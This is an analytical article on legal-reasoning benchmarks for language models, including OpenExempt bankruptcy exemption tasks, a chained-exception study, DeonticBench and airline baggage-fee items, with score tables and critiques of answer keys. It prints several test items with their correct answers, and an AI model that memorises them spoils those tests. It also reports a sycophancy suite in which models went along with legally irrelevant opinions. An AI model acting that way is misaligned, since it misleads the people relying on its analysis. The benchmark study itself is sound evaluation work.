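3. The preceding 180 days run from January 16 to July 14, 2022. Gonzalez lived in Pennsylvania for all of them, so Pennsylvania's exemptions apply.
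4. Pennsylvania has not opted out, as a bankruptcy court noted in *Allan v. Putnam County National Bank (In Re Allan)* (2010). Gonzalez may therefore choose the federal list instead.
5. The key is "Federal, Pennsylvania".

A model that uses Gonzalez's current address would choose Arizona. If it then applied Arizona's opt-out, it would also leave out the federal list and get nothing right. A model that answers only "Pennsylvania" has perfect precision but a recall of one half, for an F1 of 0.67.

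A model could also reach the right answer by a wrong method, such as choosing the state where Gonzalez lived longest, because he spent most of the 730 days in Pennsylvania. That method would fail if he had lived in Illinois until he moved to Pennsylvania on August 1, 2022. Illinois exemptions would then apply, although he would have spent only the first 17 of the 730 days there.

In *In re Dufva* (2008), the court decided that the 730 days meant calendar days rather than 24-hour periods, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). Gonzalez's dates are far enough from the boundaries that both ways of counting give the same result.

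### The five tasks

Finding the available exemptions is the first of five tasks, which follow the steps that a debtor's lawyer would take. The Gonzalez item lists no property. To see how the other tasks work, suppose that he rents his home and owns a pickup truck worth $17,000, an old hatchback worth $3,000 and a ring worth $2,500. If he uses the federal list, he gets these results:

1. *Allowable exemptions* are those of the jurisdictions open to the debtor. For Gonzalez, they are the federal and Pennsylvania exemptions.
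2. *Exemption classification* matches each asset with every exemption that covers it. The vehicle exemption covers the pickup or the hatchback, the jewelry exemption covers the ring, and the wildcard covers all three.
3. *Exemption valuation* gives the most that each exemption could protect of each asset. The vehicle exemption could protect $4,450 of the pickup or all $3,000 of the hatchback, and the jewelry exemption $1,875 of the ring. The wildcard could protect $15,425 of the pickup, since Gonzalez has no home to claim, or all of either other asset.
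4. *Non-exempt assets* is the smallest total value that the debtor must leave unprotected. On the federal list it is $750. The model has to give a figure for each jurisdiction available.
5. *Optimal exemptions* is the full schedule for the best jurisdiction, with the exemptions that protect each asset and the dollar amount of each.

In classification and valuation, the model can consider each asset separately. The wildcard amounts in the third task add up to $20,925, although Gonzalez has only $15,425 of wildcard to use. From the fourth task on, the assets compete for it. The main decision is where to use the vehicle exemption, since it covers only one vehicle:

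| | Used on the hatchback | Used on the pickup |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle exemption | $3,000 | $4,450 |
| Jewelry exemption | $1,875 | $1,875 |
| Wildcard | $15,425 | $15,425 |
| Total protected | $20,300 | $21,750 |
| Unprotected | $2,200 | $750 |

Using the vehicle exemption on the hatchback protects that car completely but leaves $1,450 of the exemption unused. The better schedule applies the full $4,450 to the pickup. The wildcard then protects another $11,800 of the pickup, all $3,000 of the hatchback and the $625 of the ring that the jewelry exemption does not cover. This schedule leaves $750 unprotected, as do several others. To finish the fifth task, a model would have to repeat the work with Pennsylvania's exemptions and compare the totals.

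The filing date matters here too. On April 1, 2025, the federal limits rose by about 13%, and the vehicle exemption went from $4,450 to $5,025. If Gonzalez had filed a year later, the same rules would have led to Pennsylvania law, but the higher federal limits would have protected all three assets in full. As with SARA's Prolog, a researcher can update the limits in the statutes and the records and compute new keys.

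### How the solver finds the best schedule

For classification and valuation, the program can take the answers from the labels and the limits for the relevant jurisdiction. The last two tasks require a search, for which the solver uses *branch and bound*, a method that finds the best combination without trying every one.

The solver builds a schedule one decision at a time and keeps the best complete schedule found so far. Before extending a partial schedule, it calculates the most that the remaining exemptions could protect. If adding that amount would not beat the best schedule, the solver discards the partial schedule and every schedule that could be built from it.

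In the example, suppose the solver has already found the schedule that leaves $750 unprotected, and next comes to the schedules that don't use the vehicle exemption. The jewelry exemption and the wildcard can protect at most $17,300 between them, so these schedules would leave at least $5,200 of the $22,500 unprotected. The solver can skip them all, because none could be better than the one it has already found.

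### Supplying earlier steps

A mistake in the first task can make the answers to all the later tasks wrong. If a model chose Arizona for Gonzalez, it would match his truck and ring with Arizona exemptions, and its final schedule would be wrong even if it did all the matching and arithmetic correctly. A low score on the fifth task alone would not show which task the model first got wrong.

OpenExempt can therefore put the correct results of earlier steps into the prompt. The researcher sets the first and last steps that the model must solve. If these are the second and the fifth, the prompt gives the result of the first step, which is the jurisdictions whose exemptions are available, and the model solves the other four. A task that ends at the first step has one version, a task that ends at the second has two, and so on up to five, which makes 15 in all.

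Servantez and colleagues compare these versions to separate what they call *stage error*, a failure at the task itself, from *propagation error*, which comes from relying on an earlier wrong conclusion. They found that correct earlier steps usually raise scores but sometimes lower them.

Supplying a step can also change how much a model has to read, so the comparison is imperfect. For example, one published item lists the exemptions for each asset and leaves out where the debtors have lived. A higher score on such an item could come partly from the shorter story.

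### Jurisdiction as a setting

Every SARA case uses the same nine sections of federal tax law. In OpenExempt, a researcher lists the states to include, and the program randomly picks one as the state whose exemptions the debtor may use. The prompt contains the exemption statutes of every listed state. With all five states and the federal list, the model gets six sets of exemptions, at most two of which apply.

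A wrong choice of law is hard to notice because a model that chooses the wrong state will still find exemptions for vehicles or household goods there, and can produce a complete schedule with real citations. A test item that supplied only the correct state's statutes could not test for this error.

Jurisdiction also affects how much work a case requires. If the state has opted out of the federal exemptions, the debtor can use only the state's list. Otherwise the model must work out the exemptions under both the state and federal lists and compare them. Because the experts labelled every asset for every jurisdiction, a researcher can generate cases with the same property under different states' laws without new legal work.

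The benchmark's three general suites differ in both the states they use and the difficulty of their cases, so comparing scores across them does not isolate the effect of jurisdiction. The basic suite uses Wisconsin and Illinois, with two assets and two or three residences per debtor. The intermediate suite uses Arizona, Pennsylvania and Oregon, with more assets, more residences and misleading statements. The advanced suite uses all five states, with still more assets and residences. Six other suites vary one kind of difficulty at a time, such as the number of residences, but none varies only the set of states.

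Real disputes over which exemptions apply can also be harder than the Gonzalez item. Marlar's decision concerned Dean Rody and Soroya Mohammadpour, who lived in Arizona until May 16, 2011, moved to Massachusetts the next day and filed for bankruptcy five weeks later. The 730-day rule pointed to Arizona, so the trustee, who administers the property for the creditors, argued that they had to use Arizona's exemptions. But Arizona's opt-out refers to "residents of this state", and the couple no longer lived there.

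Marlar let them use the federal list, relying on a sentence in section 522(b)(3) that makes it available to debtors whom the domicile rule would otherwise leave without any exemption. Courts are divided on whether a state's exemptions follow people who move away, and Oskvig (2014) sorts them into three camps. Anti-extraterritoriality courts confine a state's exemptions to that state, preemption courts hold that federal law overrides such limits, and state-specific courts go by the wording of each state's law.

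OpenExempt's statute records include opt-out provisions. If its program applies Arizona's opt-out to everyone for whom the 730-day rule selects Arizona law, the answer key for a couple like this would be "Arizona", while under Marlar's ruling it would be "Federal". A model that read the word "residents" literally would lose credit for a defensible answer. Removing that word from the statute in the prompt would solve the problem. Such cases are likely because Arizona is one of the benchmark's five states and its debtors can have up to five residences.

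### Objective answers and realism

Servantez and colleagues wanted complex problems that closely resemble real ones and have objectively correct answers, so they cut or changed provisions that conflicted with these goals. They state that they did not aim to model bankruptcy law perfectly.

Vague standards were the most obvious obstacle to writing an answer key. Section 522(d)(10) protects alimony and some pension payments only "to the extent reasonably necessary for the support of the debtor" and any dependents. Two judges could disagree about whether a debtor needs all of a $2,000 monthly payment, so the key could not give one correct amount. The group left out provisions like this, chose mainly tangible property, and avoided exemptions that depend on complicated facts about the debtor, such as disability or profession.

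The descriptions of the remaining property include facts that help determine which exemptions apply. Section 522(d)(9) covers "professionally prescribed health aids", and one case includes an oxygen concentrator that is "physician authorized". The same case includes a cabin "used year-round as the principal residence", which settles whether the home exemption can apply. A lawyer would normally have to ask the client for these facts, but in OpenExempt the model only has to recognise that the description meets the condition.

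References to other laws caused a different problem, because the model would have to recall text that was not in the prompt. One Pennsylvania exemption covers "Uniforms and accoutrements as provided by 51 Pa.C.S. § 4103". Dropping such references or copying in the relevant words prevents failures due to poor recall, but it also reduces how much the model has to follow a rule from one statute to another.

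The group also excluded any exemption whose logic did not fit their records. Their constraints cover amounts, numbers of items and relationships between exemptions, which is enough for many provisions, but they cannot represent a person's intentions. Section 522(o), for example, reduces the protection for a home to the extent that its value comes from property that the debtor disposed of in the previous ten years to defraud creditors. A court applying it has to decide why the debtor disposed of the property, which the solver cannot compute.

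*In re O'Lexa* (2007) is an example of what these choices leave out. Arlene O'Lexa filed for bankruptcy without her husband because of credit card debts in her own name. The couple's Pennsylvania home was worth enough to pay the debts. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit let her keep it because Pennsylvania law protects a home that spouses own together in a certain way from the creditors of only one of them. The federal list at the time would have protected $18,450 of the home's value.

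The trustee had argued that a Pennsylvania statute on debts for family necessities made the home available to creditors. No Pennsylvania court seemed to have decided the point, so the judges had to predict how the state's supreme court would rule. OpenExempt avoids such questions by always assuming that couples own everything in equal shares.

Cutting the uncertain parts makes a wrong answer easier to interpret. When a model gives an answer that differs from the Gonzalez key, it has probably misapplied a rule or miscounted days rather than taken a reasonable view of an unsettled question. Servantez and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not reflect the ambiguity common in legal practice, and they recommend using it alongside other tests.

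The benchmark's size does not make up for this, because its 9,765 items all draw on the same assets, templates and six sets of exemptions. Generating another 10,000 items would make the scores more precise, but to cover another state, experts would have to encode its statutes and label the assets again.

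## Controlled experiments on what makes a case hard

Models do worse on OpenExempt's general suites as the bankruptcy cases get harder. GPT-5 scored 0.933 for the full exemption schedule on the basic suite, 0.744 on the intermediate one and 0.404 on the advanced one. Servantez and colleagues, who released the paper in January 2026, tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025, and none scored above 0.63 on any task in the advanced suite. But the advanced cases are harder in several ways at once, so these scores do not show which of them lowered performance.

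In the six OpenExempt suites that vary one difficulty at a time, the program generated 100 test cases per setting and kept the rest of the configuration fixed, so a large fall in the score probably comes from the setting that changed. These experiments can identify causes of failure, but they don't measure how often those causes occur in real cases. OpenExempt has debtors with four homes because the researchers chose to include them, and only court records could show how many real debtors have moved that often.

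The program also draws every case at random, so two settings have similar but not identical debtors. With 100 cases in each setting, a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

### Past homes

One suite tests only the choice of law. The facts list between one and five homes and no property, the prompt includes the laws of all five states, and the model names the jurisdictions whose exemptions the debtor may use. These are the F1 scores of six of the models:

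| Model | 1 home | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.665 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.880 | 0.735 | 0.705 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.983 | 0.920 | 0.821 | 0.710 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.840 | 0.695 | 0.657 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.910 | 0.778 | 0.579 | 0.366 | 0.374 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.820 | 0.524 | 0.468 | 0.371 | 0.372 |

The stronger models' scores dropped sharply between three and four homes and then leveled off. At four homes, nine of the 13 models scored between 0.693 and 0.735, including GPT-4.1, which was much weaker than GPT-5 on most other tasks. If the nine had made unrelated mistakes, chance would have spread their scores roughly twice as widely, so they probably failed on the same items.

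One possible reason is the domicile rule. The 730-day stage always gives the answer when the debtor has had only one home. A debtor who has moved several times is more likely to have lived in two or three states during the earlier 180 days, so the model has to count the days in each. The two periods cover only 910 days, so a fifth home may fall outside them and add little difficulty, which would fit the levelling off.

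A flawed answer key could produce the same scores, because capable models would agree with each other and disagree with the key. Arizona's opt-out, which applies only to residents, could cause such disagreements. Debtors who have moved more often are more likely to have left the state whose law applies. If the nine models named the same "wrong" jurisdictions on the items they missed, someone should check the key for those items by hand.

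Unclear dates are a less likely cause. Each extra home adds a date, so unclear dates would lower scores steadily, but the largest drop comes at the fourth home. In one published item, a couple moved on "9.10.2021", which could mean September 10 or October 9, but their next move, on September 12, shows that it means September 10. Other items may contain no such clue.

The scores also don't show how often models chose the wrong state. A model that names the wrong state but correctly adds "Federal" still gets 0.50, so a model averaging 0.70 may have named the wrong state in well over 30 of the 100 cases.

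### More possessions

Servantez and colleagues report scores for full schedules as F1. Every such score in the controlled suites fits the formula 2p / (1 + p), where p is a whole number of hundredths, which is the F1 for a precision of 1 and a recall of p. It looks as if the grader accepted or rejected each schedule as a whole, and p is the share it accepted. If so, a score of 0.611 means that 44 schedules out of 100 were accepted, and 0.182 means that 10 were.

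The grader accepts any legally valid schedule that protects as much as the best one, even if it uses different exemptions from the answer key. But one wrong entry can void the whole schedule, so a model that handles five possessions correctly and claims too much for the sixth seems to get no credit.

In the suite that varies the number of assets, all debtors are single and have had two homes. These are the numbers of accepted schedules out of 100, converted from the published scores:

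| Model | 2 assets | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90 | 88 | 82 | 84 |
| o3 | 99 | 91 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 94 | 86 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 72 | 58 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66 | 51 | 40 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 | 30 | 16 | 10 |

GPT-5's published score fell from 0.947 with two assets to 0.913 with eight, a loss of six schedules that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.611 to 0.182.

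Servantez and colleagues attribute such falls to assets competing for the same limited exemptions. Their evidence is that scores fell much less on tasks that treat each asset separately. Llama 4 Scout's score fell by 0.057 on matching assets with exemptions and by 0.348 on the full schedule. However, the two tasks are graded differently. The matching score is an average over the assets, so a mistake on one of eight loses at most an eighth of the credit for the item, while a mistake in a schedule can lose all of it.

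A longer list also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If GPT-4.1 handled every pair of assets as well as it handled a case with only two, and its mistakes were independent, it would get four pairs right in about 4% of cases (0.44⁴). It got 10% right, so its decline needs no further explanation. The same calculation predicts 96 accepted schedules for o3, which got 82. Competition between assets may explain the difference, but the prediction rests on a single failure among o3's two-asset cases. A cleaner test would add assets that each have their own exemption, which would lengthen the list without creating competition.

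### Irrelevant facts and stated opinions

A *distractor* is a true but legally irrelevant fact. In one published item, the facts about Megha and Dalia Joshi include an $8,150 savings account. The account is in a debtor's name, but the money was an irrevocable gift to a 14-year-old nephew, so it does not belong to the couple. Megha also spends 28 days in Arizona on a boating course, which does not change the couple's domicile.

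Another suite adds people's opinions about the assets or the exemptions, which have no legal force. This tests for *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with what someone says. A third suite uses both distractors and opinions. The cases in all three have four assets and three homes, as do those in a baseline without any such statements. These are again accepted schedules out of 100:

| Model | Baseline | Distractors | Opinions | Both |
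|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73 | 36 | 59 | 29 |
| o3 | 78 | 8 | 62 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 47 | 61 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 34 | 59 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 18 | 29 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 30 | 14 | 9 |

With distractors, o3's published score fell from 0.876 to 0.148, the largest drop of any model. Distractors had much less effect on its scores for the other tasks. Its score rose from 0.816 to 0.832 for matching assets with exemptions and fell from 0.868 to 0.764 for the total left unprotected. Servantez and colleagues conclude that models can ignore irrelevant statements in simple tasks but make mistakes when the same statements appear in a complex one.

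All-or-nothing grading is another possible explanation. If o3 listed the nephew's account among the Joshis' possessions and used the wildcard to protect it, its matching score would barely change, because that score averages over the assets. The unprotected total could also stay correct if the couple had enough of the wildcard left over. But the grader would reject the schedule because it contained an invalid claim.

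The prompt does little to prevent this. It requires an entry under "the exact asset description provided in the fact pattern" and has no instruction to leave out other people's property. Its assumption of joint ownership covers "all assets mentioned" unless the facts explicitly state otherwise. Claiming the nephew's money is still a legal mistake, but a different one from failing to allocate exemptions. Regrading the saved replies without such entries would show how much of o3's fall comes from this mistake. Only four of o3's replies in all the tests were malformed, so unreadable output does not explain the fall.

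The opinions add no property to list, and they reduced o3's performance much less than distractors did. GPT-4.1's performance fell more with opinions than with distractors. The opinions lowered its scores even on simple tasks, with matching falling from 0.313 to 0.143. GPT-5 and o3 scored slightly higher on matching when the facts included opinions, so GPT-4.1 seems to have been unusually likely to accept the opinions as true.

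On one task, choosing the jurisdictions, all six reasoning models scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher on cases with distractors. Servantez and colleagues suggest that irrelevant information can encourage more careful analysis. A simpler possibility is that the random draw produced easier residence histories for the distractor cases, which would have raised all six scores.

### Supplying earlier steps

In the suite that puts the answers to earlier steps into the prompt, all debtors are married couples with six assets and four homes. GPT-5's scores were as follows, with accepted schedules out of 100 in brackets:

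| Latest step supplied | Unprotected total | Full schedule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.650 | 0.611 (44) |
| Available jurisdictions | 0.917 | 0.788 (65) |
| Exemptions for each asset | 0.588 | 0.780 (64) |
| Dollar limit for each exemption | 0.557 | 0.876 (78) |
| Unprotected total | – | 0.658 (49) |

Models did much better when given the jurisdictions, which confirms that mistakes about past homes cause errors in later steps. But GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did worse at finding the unprotected total when given the exemptions that covered each asset than when they had to work everything out themselves. Servantez and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning teaches models to solve a problem from start to finish, and that starting from a partial solution disrupts this.

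The right-hand column is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the partial solution disrupted GPT-5's reasoning. If it had, GPT-5 should also have scored lower on the longer task of writing the full schedule, because a model can only write the best schedule if it finds the smallest unprotected total for at least one jurisdiction. Supplying the exemptions raised that score instead.

One task asks for a schedule covering only the best jurisdiction, while the other asks for a total for every available jurisdiction. The published full-schedule item that omits where the debtors have lived shows why this difference could matter. Its prompt includes only the latest solved step, so the list of available jurisdictions is missing too, and the model has to infer from the citations that both federal and Oregon law are available.

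That schedule can still be worked out without the missing facts, because the citations contain enough information. But if the items about unprotected totals follow the same pattern, a model could easily overlook one of the jurisdictions. A model that gave one correct total out of two would score 0.67 for the item. The large gain from supplying the jurisdictions alone fits this explanation, since only in that setting does the prompt name them outright. Adding a line with their names to the other prompts would test this explanation.

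The low score after the last step may have a similar cause. The unprotected total is the result a model's schedule should achieve, but it doesn't show which exemptions cover which assets. Two weaker models made almost no use of it, and their scores fell from 0.113 to 0.039 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 0.165 to 0.020 for Gemma 3.

Some of the supplied answers also conflicted with the benchmark's key. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, checked 100 full-schedule items that supply dollar limits and found conflicts in 33. For one couple's $8,200 car, the prompt limits the vehicle exemption to $4,450, while the key uses that exemption to protect the whole car. The program had applied the exemption once, although the benchmark's records allow a couple to claim it twice. A model that used the supplied limit would leave $3,750 of the car to be covered in some other way.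 These conflicts may have lowered the scores for totals when the prompt supplied limits, but they cannot explain the fall when the prompt supplied only the exemptions, without dollar amounts.

In November 2026, Xiao and Cai reported an experiment with newer models on 69 of these items. They simplified the task by asking only for the smallest unprotected total under federal law, and they specified which exemptions applied to each asset. Each model answered every item three times: with the original dollar limits, with corrected limits and with none. These are the correct answers out of 69:

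| Model | Original limits | Corrected limits | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

When no limits were supplied, all three models got every total right. The task is easier than it looks because the correct total is zero in 49 of the 69 cases, but the models were also right in the other 20. Telling the models which exemptions applied did not disrupt their reasoning when the question asked for one federal total.

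The faulty limits mainly hurt Haiku 5.5. Of its 19 wrong answers, 16 came from the 19 cases in which accepting the limits would change the total. Only five of its answers matched the total those limits would produce, so it did not simply follow them. With the corrected limits, Haiku got one fewer case right. GPT6 Luna also got one fewer right, but only because its reply was in the wrong format. Gemma got five fewer right, which is weak evidence that even correct intermediate results can lower accuracy, because Xiao and Cai collected only one reply per case and setting.

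### Chained exceptions

OpenExempt's exemptions interact through dollar limits. A case can also be hard because an exception to a rule has its own exception. Simpson, Kozak and Doake tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic on such rules in *Confidently Wrong* (July 2026), though not every model on every set of rules. Their company, Aethis, sells a rule engine that competes with using a language model alone.

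Of the study's 225 cases, 99 concern two requirements for British citizenship, knowledge of life in the UK and knowledge of English, and use real law and official guidance. Another 68 use an invented statute on spacecraft crews, and 58 use an invented insurance policy modelled on clauses from the London market. The models received the rules as text and the facts as labelled values, such as an age and a number of flight hours, and had to decide whether the person or claim qualified.

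The spacecraft statute requires pilots to be ready for flight, with these exceptions:

1. A pilot normally needs a licence and at least 500 flight hours.
2. Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt.
3. That exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
4. Pilots with at least 1,000 flight hours are always exempt.

A 59-year-old pilot with 1,000 hours and no licence fails the first rule and is too young for the second, but qualifies under the fourth. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the pilot in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer each time.

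Simpson and colleagues ran most of the models in March and several again in April, using the same prompt. The spacecraft results were:

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68/68 | not rerun |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68/68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61/68 | 67/68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62/68 | 60/68 |
| GPT-5 mini | 51/68 | not rerun |

GPT-5 nano, the cheapest model, got 22 of 48 right on a smaller set. Every frontier model tested on the citizenship cases got all of them right. Simpson and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to the chain of exceptions rather than to legal rules in general.

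The comparison does not isolate the chain as well as OpenExempt's suites isolate their settings, because the spacecraft and citizenship cases differ in more than the depth of their exceptions. The researchers also wrote 20 of the spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed, which makes failures look more common. They say typical cases are outside the study's scope.

The insurance cases include a better-controlled pair. The policy excludes damage done only to reach a defective part, but covers it on projects worth at least £100 million. It withdraws that cover if the defect is in the design, then restores it on projects worth at least £500 million. In March, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected a design claim on a £500 million project, exactly at the threshold, but correctly accepted an otherwise identical claim at £800 million. Both claims require the same chain of exceptions, so the depth of that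 chain alone cannot explain the mistake.

Simpson and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven spacecraft cases it had failed, and it was wrong all 70 times. A majority vote among repeated answers would not have caught these errors. "Confidently" in the study's title refers to this repetition. The study asked the models only for a verdict and their reasoning, so it did not measure their confidence, and a model can repeat a wrong answer and still report low confidence if asked.

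A more detailed prompt did not fix the problem either. When the researchers told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently, it wrongly rejected only four people instead of seven, but wrongly accepted 20. Its score fell from 61 to 44.

By April, most of the original failures had disappeared. Opus 4.6 missed one spacecraft case instead of seven, and GPT-5.4, which had missed two of the 58 insurance cases, solved all 58 and 16 new ones. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the companies had changed the models without changing their names. The test software is another possible cause. It had earlier cut off some of GPT-5.3's replies and counted them as wrong, so the model appeared to solve three of 11 insurance cases instead of seven.

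The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance cases. Opus 4.7 got 18 right and Sonnet 4.6 got 19. GPT-5.4 got 19 with its default settings, under which it answered without extended reasoning, and all 20 with reasoning set to low. All three runs with errors accepted the same invalid claim. Aethis's engine scored 100% throughout, but on most cases this means only that it reproduced rules people had already encoded for it. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases and their answers, and no insurance specialist checked them.

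Simpson and colleagues also tested the engine on nine LegalBench tasks, with 949 cases that others had written. Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each case, and the engine applied the rule. This combination got 94.8% of the cases right. Without the engine, Opus 4.7 got 92.6%, Sonnet 4.6 got 91.8% and GPT-5.4 got 62.7%.

GPT-5.4's low score comes mostly from the prompt. On a task about contract clauses, it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions when the prompt included LegalBench's worked examples. Removing the examples raised its accuracy from 53.9% to 92.9% on the half of the questions that counted towards the result.

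The engine's advantage over Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose. They picked three because the rules have several conditions, which suits the engine, and they had seen all the test cases for those three while developing it. The largest gap was on a task about loan agreements, where the engine got all 27 cases right and Sonnet got 16, but Opus got 26. On the six tasks chosen at random, the engine's lead over both models was small enough to be due to chance. Most of those six involve deciding whether a single clause or post fits a category, so they barely test chained exceptions.

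## Tests built from real decisions, housing law and airline rules

OpenExempt's debtors and the spacecraft pilots are invented. DeonticBench, which Dou and colleagues released in April 2026, relies more on material that already existed: immigration decisions, a survey of eviction law, an airline's baggage rules and the SARA tax cases. "Deontic" refers to what rules require, permit or forbid. The benchmark has 6,232 tasks in five parts, each with a smaller "hard" subset:

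| Part | Tasks | Hard subset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax computations (SARA) | 100 | 35 | Dollar amount |
| Tax claims (SARA) | 276 | 30 | Yes or no |
| Airline baggage fees | 300 | 80 | Dollar amount |
| State housing law | 5,314 | 78 | Yes or no |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | Accepted or dismissed |

Housing questions make up 85% of the tasks, so an overall average would mostly measure housing. Dou and colleagues report each part separately.

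As in the SARA experiments, a model can answer directly or write its own Prolog program. According to the project page, it writes the program after seeing zero, one or two worked examples. Abstentions count as wrong answers, so on tasks with two possible answers, programs that crash can push a score well below the level of guessing.

### From an immigration decision to a test item

The Administrative Appeals Office (AAO) hears appeals against decisions of U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services and against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decisions about bonds. Dou and colleagues used the AAO's non-precedent decisions, which generally apply existing law to one set of facts without creating binding rules.

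One of these decisions concerns a delivery bond, which a person (the obligor) posts as security that a foreign national will appear when ICE asks. ICE sent a written request, the obligor did not produce the foreign national, and ICE declared the bond breached. Obligors have 30 days to appeal, according to a US government document on govinfo. This one argued that the immigration proceedings were invalid because the notice that began them lacked a time and place for the hearing.

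The decision became a test item in five steps:

1. Dou and colleagues collected decisions from 2022 to 2025 that had separate sections for the law, the analysis and the order. There were 6,483. They kept the period short so that the law would be roughly the same throughout.
2. They took the answer key from the order. Here the AAO dismissed the appeal.
3. They selected 242 decisions, 121 accepted and 121 dismissed.
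4. They kept the law section almost word for word. For the bond, it states that only a substantial violation is a breach. The relevant factors include the extent of the violation, whether it was intentional, whether the obligor acted in good faith and whether the obligor tried to comply.
5. GPT-5 mini extracted the facts from the analysis, leaving out the outcome, and people revised the result.

The label "accepted" covers both petitions the AAO approved and cases it *remanded*, or sent back to the original office, typically because evidence was missing or that office had made a procedural error. A remand leaves open whether the person qualifies, but the instructions for writing programs allow the output "Accepted" only if the case meets every condition for acceptance. A model could therefore correctly conclude that a petitioner had not yet proved eligibility and be marked wrong because the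 AAO had remanded the case.

Only 20.1% of the 6,483 decisions were acceptances, so without balancing, a model could get about 80% right by always answering "dismissed". But scores on the balanced set do not carry over to a real caseload. If a model gets 70% of the acceptances and 70% of the dismissals right, then in the original mix of cases, 63% of the appeals it labels "accepted" would be dismissals.

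Dou and colleagues say that the imbalance limited the size of the final set. The imbalance cannot be the only reason, since 20.1% of 6,483 is about 1,300 acceptances, enough for a balanced set ten times as large. Their other filters, or the sampling itself, must have removed most of the acceptances.

The selection also left a link between year and outcome. All 24 decisions from 2025 and 17 of the 19 from 2023 are acceptances, while nine of the 11 from 2022 and 110 of the 188 from 2024 are dismissals. Guessing each year's more common outcome would get 160 of the 242 decisions right, or 66%. This pattern is unlikely to help a model that hasn't been trained on any of the cases, but a model trained on some of them could learn it from dates in the facts.

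### One housing question in many states

The housing questions come from the Legal Services Corporation's *Eviction Laws Database* (2021), a research tool made for people. It covers eviction law as of January 1, 2021, in all 50 states, the District of Columbia, and eight territories and associated states. Legally trained researchers and students answered the same questions for each jurisdiction and cited the statutes that supported their answers.

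Asking the same question about each jurisdiction is useful because the answers differ. Only six states require an eviction summons to include information on how tenants can get legal aid, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *New Eviction Laws Database Reveals Striking Differences in Eviction Processes*. A model could not tell from a general impression of American eviction law that Michigan and Texas are among them; it would have to know or read each state's law.

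Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, converted the database into yes-or-no questions. Where the original question had several possible answers, they wrote a separate question for each. For example, "What types of landlord does eviction law explicitly regulate?" became five questions, including one about residential landlords and one about corporate landlords. They looked up the cited statutes on Justia, a free legal website, using the 2021 text, or the most recent text if 2021 was missing. They found at least one statute for 6,853 questions. Justia's collection has gaps, so they found none for another 9,297.

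Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion left some questions with statutes that do not bear on them, because the statutes come from the original, broader question. A provision about mobile homes may answer the question about mobile-home landlords but not the one about corporate landlords. A "no" is especially hard to derive from these statutes, because it can depend on the absence of a relevant provision anywhere in the state's eviction law, and the model sees at most ten provisions.

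One published question is whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court, and the answer marked correct is "yes". One of the two statutes supplied gives both district and municipal courts jurisdiction. The other makes the municipal court a proper place to start a case in districts where the district court is not operating. A careful reader could conclude "only in some places" and would then have to guess whether the expected answer is "yes" or "no". The original database question may have let researchers tick several courts, in which case "municipal" would have been clearly correct.

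The housing items contain no case facts. Each gives a state, its statutes and a question about what the law provides. They test close reading of statutes more than application to a case, so the total of 6,232 tasks overstates how much of the benchmark is statutory reasoning in the strict sense.

### Linda's luggage

The airline tasks in *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) do include case facts, about passengers generated at random. The researchers collected American Airlines' baggage rules and computed the answer keys with a script. They made the tasks harder by giving passengers more bags.

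In one item, Linda flies business class from Charlotte to Phoenix on a $186 ticket. She has a small backpack to carry on and four bags to check:

| Bag | Length + width + height | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 77 inches | 95 lb |
| B | 80 inches | 74 lb |
| C | 63 inches | 54 lb |
| D | 88 inches | 52 lb |

1. Two checked bags are free in business class. The third costs $150 and the fourth $200, for a total of $350.
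2. A bag that is both too large and too heavy incurs only the higher of the two fees. Bags A, B and D are so large that each costs $200, whatever its weight.
3. Bag C would cost $100 for its weight if Linda paid to check it. Free bags have a higher weight limit (70 pounds would give the published answer), so as a free bag it incurs only the $30 fee for its size. Linda should therefore use one of her free places for bag C.
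4. The total is $186 + $350 + $600 + $30 = $1,166.

A model that overlooked the choice in step 3 would answer $1,236. A model that made the right choice but added the size and weight fees together would answer $1,566, because bags A and B would cost $400 each. Zhou and colleagues found that models often added the fees even though the rules supplied with the question forbid it.

### Programs that have to match the key

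Every task in DeonticBench comes with a *reference program*, a Prolog program that encodes the rules and facts and prints the answer. Dou and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write these programs, including new ones for SARA. The procedure was:

1. o3 translates the statutes for one task into Prolog, then writes a program for the question.
2. The software runs the result. It passes if it finishes within 20 seconds without errors or warnings and prints the answer in the key.
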